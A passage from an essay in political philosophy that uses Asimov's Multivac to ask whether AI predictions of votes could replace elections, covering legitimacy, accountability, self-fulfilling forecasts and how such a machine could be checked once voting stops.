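But Grace can also use an election to withhold her support. If she and most of her neighbours stop trusting it, they can refuse to take part, and everybody will see the empty polling stations. A government elected by 12% of the people has trouble claiming that the country supports it. Multivac needs only Norman's cooperation, and in the story the law doesn't allow him to refuse. A perfect machine would detect that people had lost faith in it, but they couldn't stop it by staying at home. Enoch's idea of sovereignty describes this loss, since the result may match what Grace wants even though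 she had no say in it.

Losing candidates would also have less to contest. Today they can ask for a recount after a close election, with observers from each party watching. If they asked Multivac's operators to run the program again, it would presumably produce the same result.

Revel and Pénigaud add that nobody would be answerable for the decision. A language model can produce a plausible justification for anything it is asked about, so its explanations are little evidence of why it acted as it did. Companies, churches and states can keep to a consistent account of themselves, which lets others know what to expect from them. Officials and judges can also care about the principles they apply and be held morally responsible for applying them badly. Revel and Pénigaud connect this with the idea of a right to a human decision.

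Current models explain themselves inconsistently, but a better machine might not. Machines may never have moral responsibility, but a machine that only counts may not need any. A ballot box isn't responsible for anything either, and voters in a secret ballot never have to explain themselves. People blame officials who run an election badly, and they blame the winner if he governs badly. Multivac's country could treat its engineers the same way, as long as somebody could find out what they had done. In the story, Norman worries that people will blame him if the result turns out badly, though he has no control over it.

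Any system of AI representatives has to apply some decision rule, and Lazar and Manuali find it hard to see why the people who lose under it should accept the result. They think that a procedure for making collective decisions should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models can't meet these conditions now and arguably never will. A perfect Multivac could be fair and secure. Simplicity is harder, because Hugh can understand "the side with more votes wins" without trusting anybody, while a half-mile-long computer requires a great deal of trust. If he knew that the machine was perfect, he would know that he would also have lost an actual vote, which is some reason to accept the result, but he has only the government's word that it is perfect.

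### Deferring to a machine that knows you

Revel and Pénigaud's last objection concerns blind deference. They say part of AI's appeal in politics is the thought that it might be wiser than people. They see this as a new form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. In a democracy, citizens may choose leaders who know more than they do, but the choice is conditional, and they can withdraw it. Nobody would seem qualified to withdraw authority from a machine that everyone considers more intelligent than any human.

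Multivac doesn't quite fit this description, because it is only supposed to predict how people would vote, not determine how the country should be run. But it creates a similar difficulty. If Hugh starts a campaign to bring back elections, the government can tell him that Multivac's prediction already accounts for his opinion and that most citizens are happy with things as they are. He can't point to a low turnout or a narrow result to show otherwise.

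Revel and Pénigaud, drawing on Estlund, warn that anyone who claimed to embody perfectly what the people want could use the claim to silence opponents, in the name of a will those opponents supposedly share. Unlike most objections to prediction, this one gets stronger as the model improves. Elected politicians visibly don't match the wishes of the people they represent, and Revel and Pénigaud think this mismatch is useful because it lets citizens keep saying that their representatives have got them wrong.

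They still see a role for AI and propose tools called "AI Reflectors", which would ask people open questions, prompt them to think again, and summarise where they agree and disagree. Citizens could use the summary for guidance, but it wouldn't determine the decision.

### Opinions that nobody needed to form

Multivac can only predict opinions that people have, or would have. Revel and Pénigaud note that people often lack a ready, informed opinion and construct one when they need it, and that the result depends on the context and the options in front of them. An approaching election creates such a need. Lazar and Manuali likewise object that AI representatives treat people's preferences as basically fixed, when democratic politics is partly a way of changing them. They think a design with several rounds could solve this problem, but that discussion among AI agents might still omit some of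 the mechanisms through which politics leads to better decisions.

The Forward's account of Norman suggests what might happen to people who are never asked for their opinions. He seems to feel strongly about almost nothing, and he can't say what eggs cost. He might have been just as vague in a country with elections, but his own country has given him little reason to be less so. Lavi, who is much more hopeful about AI in politics, has a related worry that people who give opinions without responsibility for the consequences may answer capriciously.

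If people had not yet formed opinions, a perfect machine could predict the ones they would have formed during a campaign. But suppose it imposes a tax that most people oppose today and would have accepted after six weeks of public argument. The citizens who would have changed their minds have never heard the arguments that would have persuaded them, and those who would have stayed opposed don't know what those arguments were and had no chance to answer them.

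Improving the forecast doesn't help here, because predicting that an argument would persuade people doesn't persuade them. The government could publish the arguments afterwards, and they would probably persuade some citizens, but those citizens would already have to pay the tax.

### When the forecast decides the result

People can react to a forecast about themselves, and they have more reason to react when it decides what happens to them. To be accurate, a published forecast of support has to remain true after people have heard it. If f(x) is the support that a proposal would have after the machine announced x, the machine needs to find a number for which

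x = f(x)

Suppose some residents turn against the Sunday rule when a machine announces that they like it, so that actual support is f(x) = 0.80 − 0.4x if it announces support of x. Announcing 71% would lower support to about 52%, making the forecast wrong, but announcing 57% would be accurate. A machine that could predict people's reactions could find the accurate forecast, and at least one always exists if support changes smoothly with the announcement.

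However, a binding forecast passes the rule if it predicts majority support and rejects it otherwise, and actual support may change abruptly at that threshold. Suppose some residents resent whatever the machine imposes, so that 46% support the rule if it passes and 54% support it if it fails. If the machine predicts a majority, the rule passes and only 46% support it, but if it predicts no majority, the rule fails and 54% support it. Any prediction is therefore wrong, even with complete information about the residents.

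The opposite reaction causes a different problem. If people like to be on the winning side, support might be 55% when the rule passes and 45% when it fails. Either forecast would then come true. The machine's designers would have to choose between them, and their choice would decide whether the town had cars on Sundays. Nobody could tell this from the machine's record, which would still be perfect.

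A government could avoid these reactions by keeping each forecast secret until the decision took effect. People would still know that a machine was deciding and might behave with it in mind. If Multivac's data includes what people buy, Grace may wonder how buying expensive eggs will affect the result, whereas in an ordinary election she knows which of her acts is her vote. A perfect machine would correct for any attempt to influence it, but she would still be living differently because of it.

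The machine could instead predict how people would vote if it had never been built. But after a few decades of Multivac, the country no longer has citizens who have followed campaigns and voted all their lives, so the machine would have to predict the votes of hypothetical ones.

Revel and Pénigaud begin their article with a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), whose narrator suspects that if anybody found the formula for human wants, people might stop wanting altogether. "Who wants to want according to a little table?" he asks. Most people would probably go on wanting ordinary things, such as cheap eggs. But anyone who feels as the narrator does has a motive to do the opposite of what the table predicts, and would have a reason to act on that motive if the table decided elections.

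### Checking the machine after voting stops

Multivac's citizens would need evidence that it is perfect, which readers of the story can assume. Pew could measure its digital twins' errors because real panelists had answered the same questions, and Verasight could test its simulated voters because an election followed. Citizens could come to trust Multivac in the same way, if it correctly predicted one election after another while people still voted. Once voting stopped, there would be no new results to check its predictions against. If people then changed, perhaps because they no longer followed politics, the machine could start making mistakes, and even after thirty years of them nobody living under it could tell it from a perfect one.

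The government could survey a random sample after each decision. With 2,000 people, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the survey would reveal a large mistake but couldn't confirm a result of 51% to 49%. Lavi's worry about capriciousness also applies, since the people surveyed would know that their answers decided nothing. They may answer differently from how they would vote if it counted, and the government could only find that out by holding a binding vote.

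The government might hold real, binding elections at random and let Multivac decide the rest. The United States has 25 presidential elections in a century, so if one in five were real, the country would get about five checks on Multivac's predictions. A machine that predicts the wrong winner one time in ten would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five.

Predictions about small decisions are much easier to check. If a city makes 2,000 minor decisions a year by prediction and puts a random tenth of them to a real vote, it gets 200 checks a year and will almost certainly discover within months if the machine is wrong one time in ten. But people may think and vote quite differently on a presidency or a war, so success with small decisions doesn't establish that the machine is right about these larger ones, where a mistake would do the most harm.

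### Good results and small decisions

An instrumentalist about democracy would consider much of this irrelevant. On this view, elections are valuable only because they tend to have good results, such as removing bad governments peacefully. If Multivac removed bad governments just as reliably and saved everyone the trouble of a campaign, the country would have no reason to keep voting. Revel and Pénigaud accept that good outcomes matter to political legitimacy to some extent, but the instrumentalist thinks they are all that matters to it.

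This argument supports rule by machine better than it supports Multivac. Suppose that 60% of a town would vote to build a flood wall in the wrong place. A town that followed a perfect prediction of the vote would build it there. If only results matter, the town needs a machine that predicts floods, and the predicted vote is at most a clue to where the wall should go. The instrumentalist would have to show that predicted votes lead to good results, including in a country where people have stopped following politics because they no longer vote. She could compare poverty, health or crime before and after predictions replaced elections, without asking anyone how they would have voted. But she would then have to decide how much each matters, and people disagree about that too.

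Her position is more convincing for small decisions. Lazar and Manuali think that equality and authorisation matter more when the stakes are high, which suggests that they matter less when the stakes are low. Residents don't vote on when the street sweepers come. An official guesses what they would prefer, and a good model could replace that guess without taking away anyone's vote. People don't need a campaign to form an opinion about street sweeping, and they will ring the council if the sweepers wake them at five in the morning. Even someone who thinks that voting matters for its own sake could accept a prediction here.

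It is hard to tell which decisions are small. Closing the library an hour earlier on Tuesdays looks minor in a budget, but that may be the only hour when a shift worker can get there. Two hundred such cuts could amount to closing the library service, even if none of them seemed worth a vote. If a model also sorted decisions into small and large, people could lose their say on an important question because the model predicted they wouldn't mind.

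Reversibility doesn't settle it either. The council can move a bench back, but if Hugh sells his shop after six months of car-free Sundays, reopening the road won't give him back the shop. And a decision is reversible in practice only if people who dislike it can get someone to reverse it.

The ministry could still use its 71% to justify a short trial. It could close the town centre for four Sundays, help shopkeepers who lost money, and then let the residents vote on whether to continue. By then they would know what the rule was like, and their votes would show whether the forecast had been right. The ministry would have to commit to the vote before the trial began, because otherwise it could consult the model again in the fourth week and decide a vote was unnecessary.
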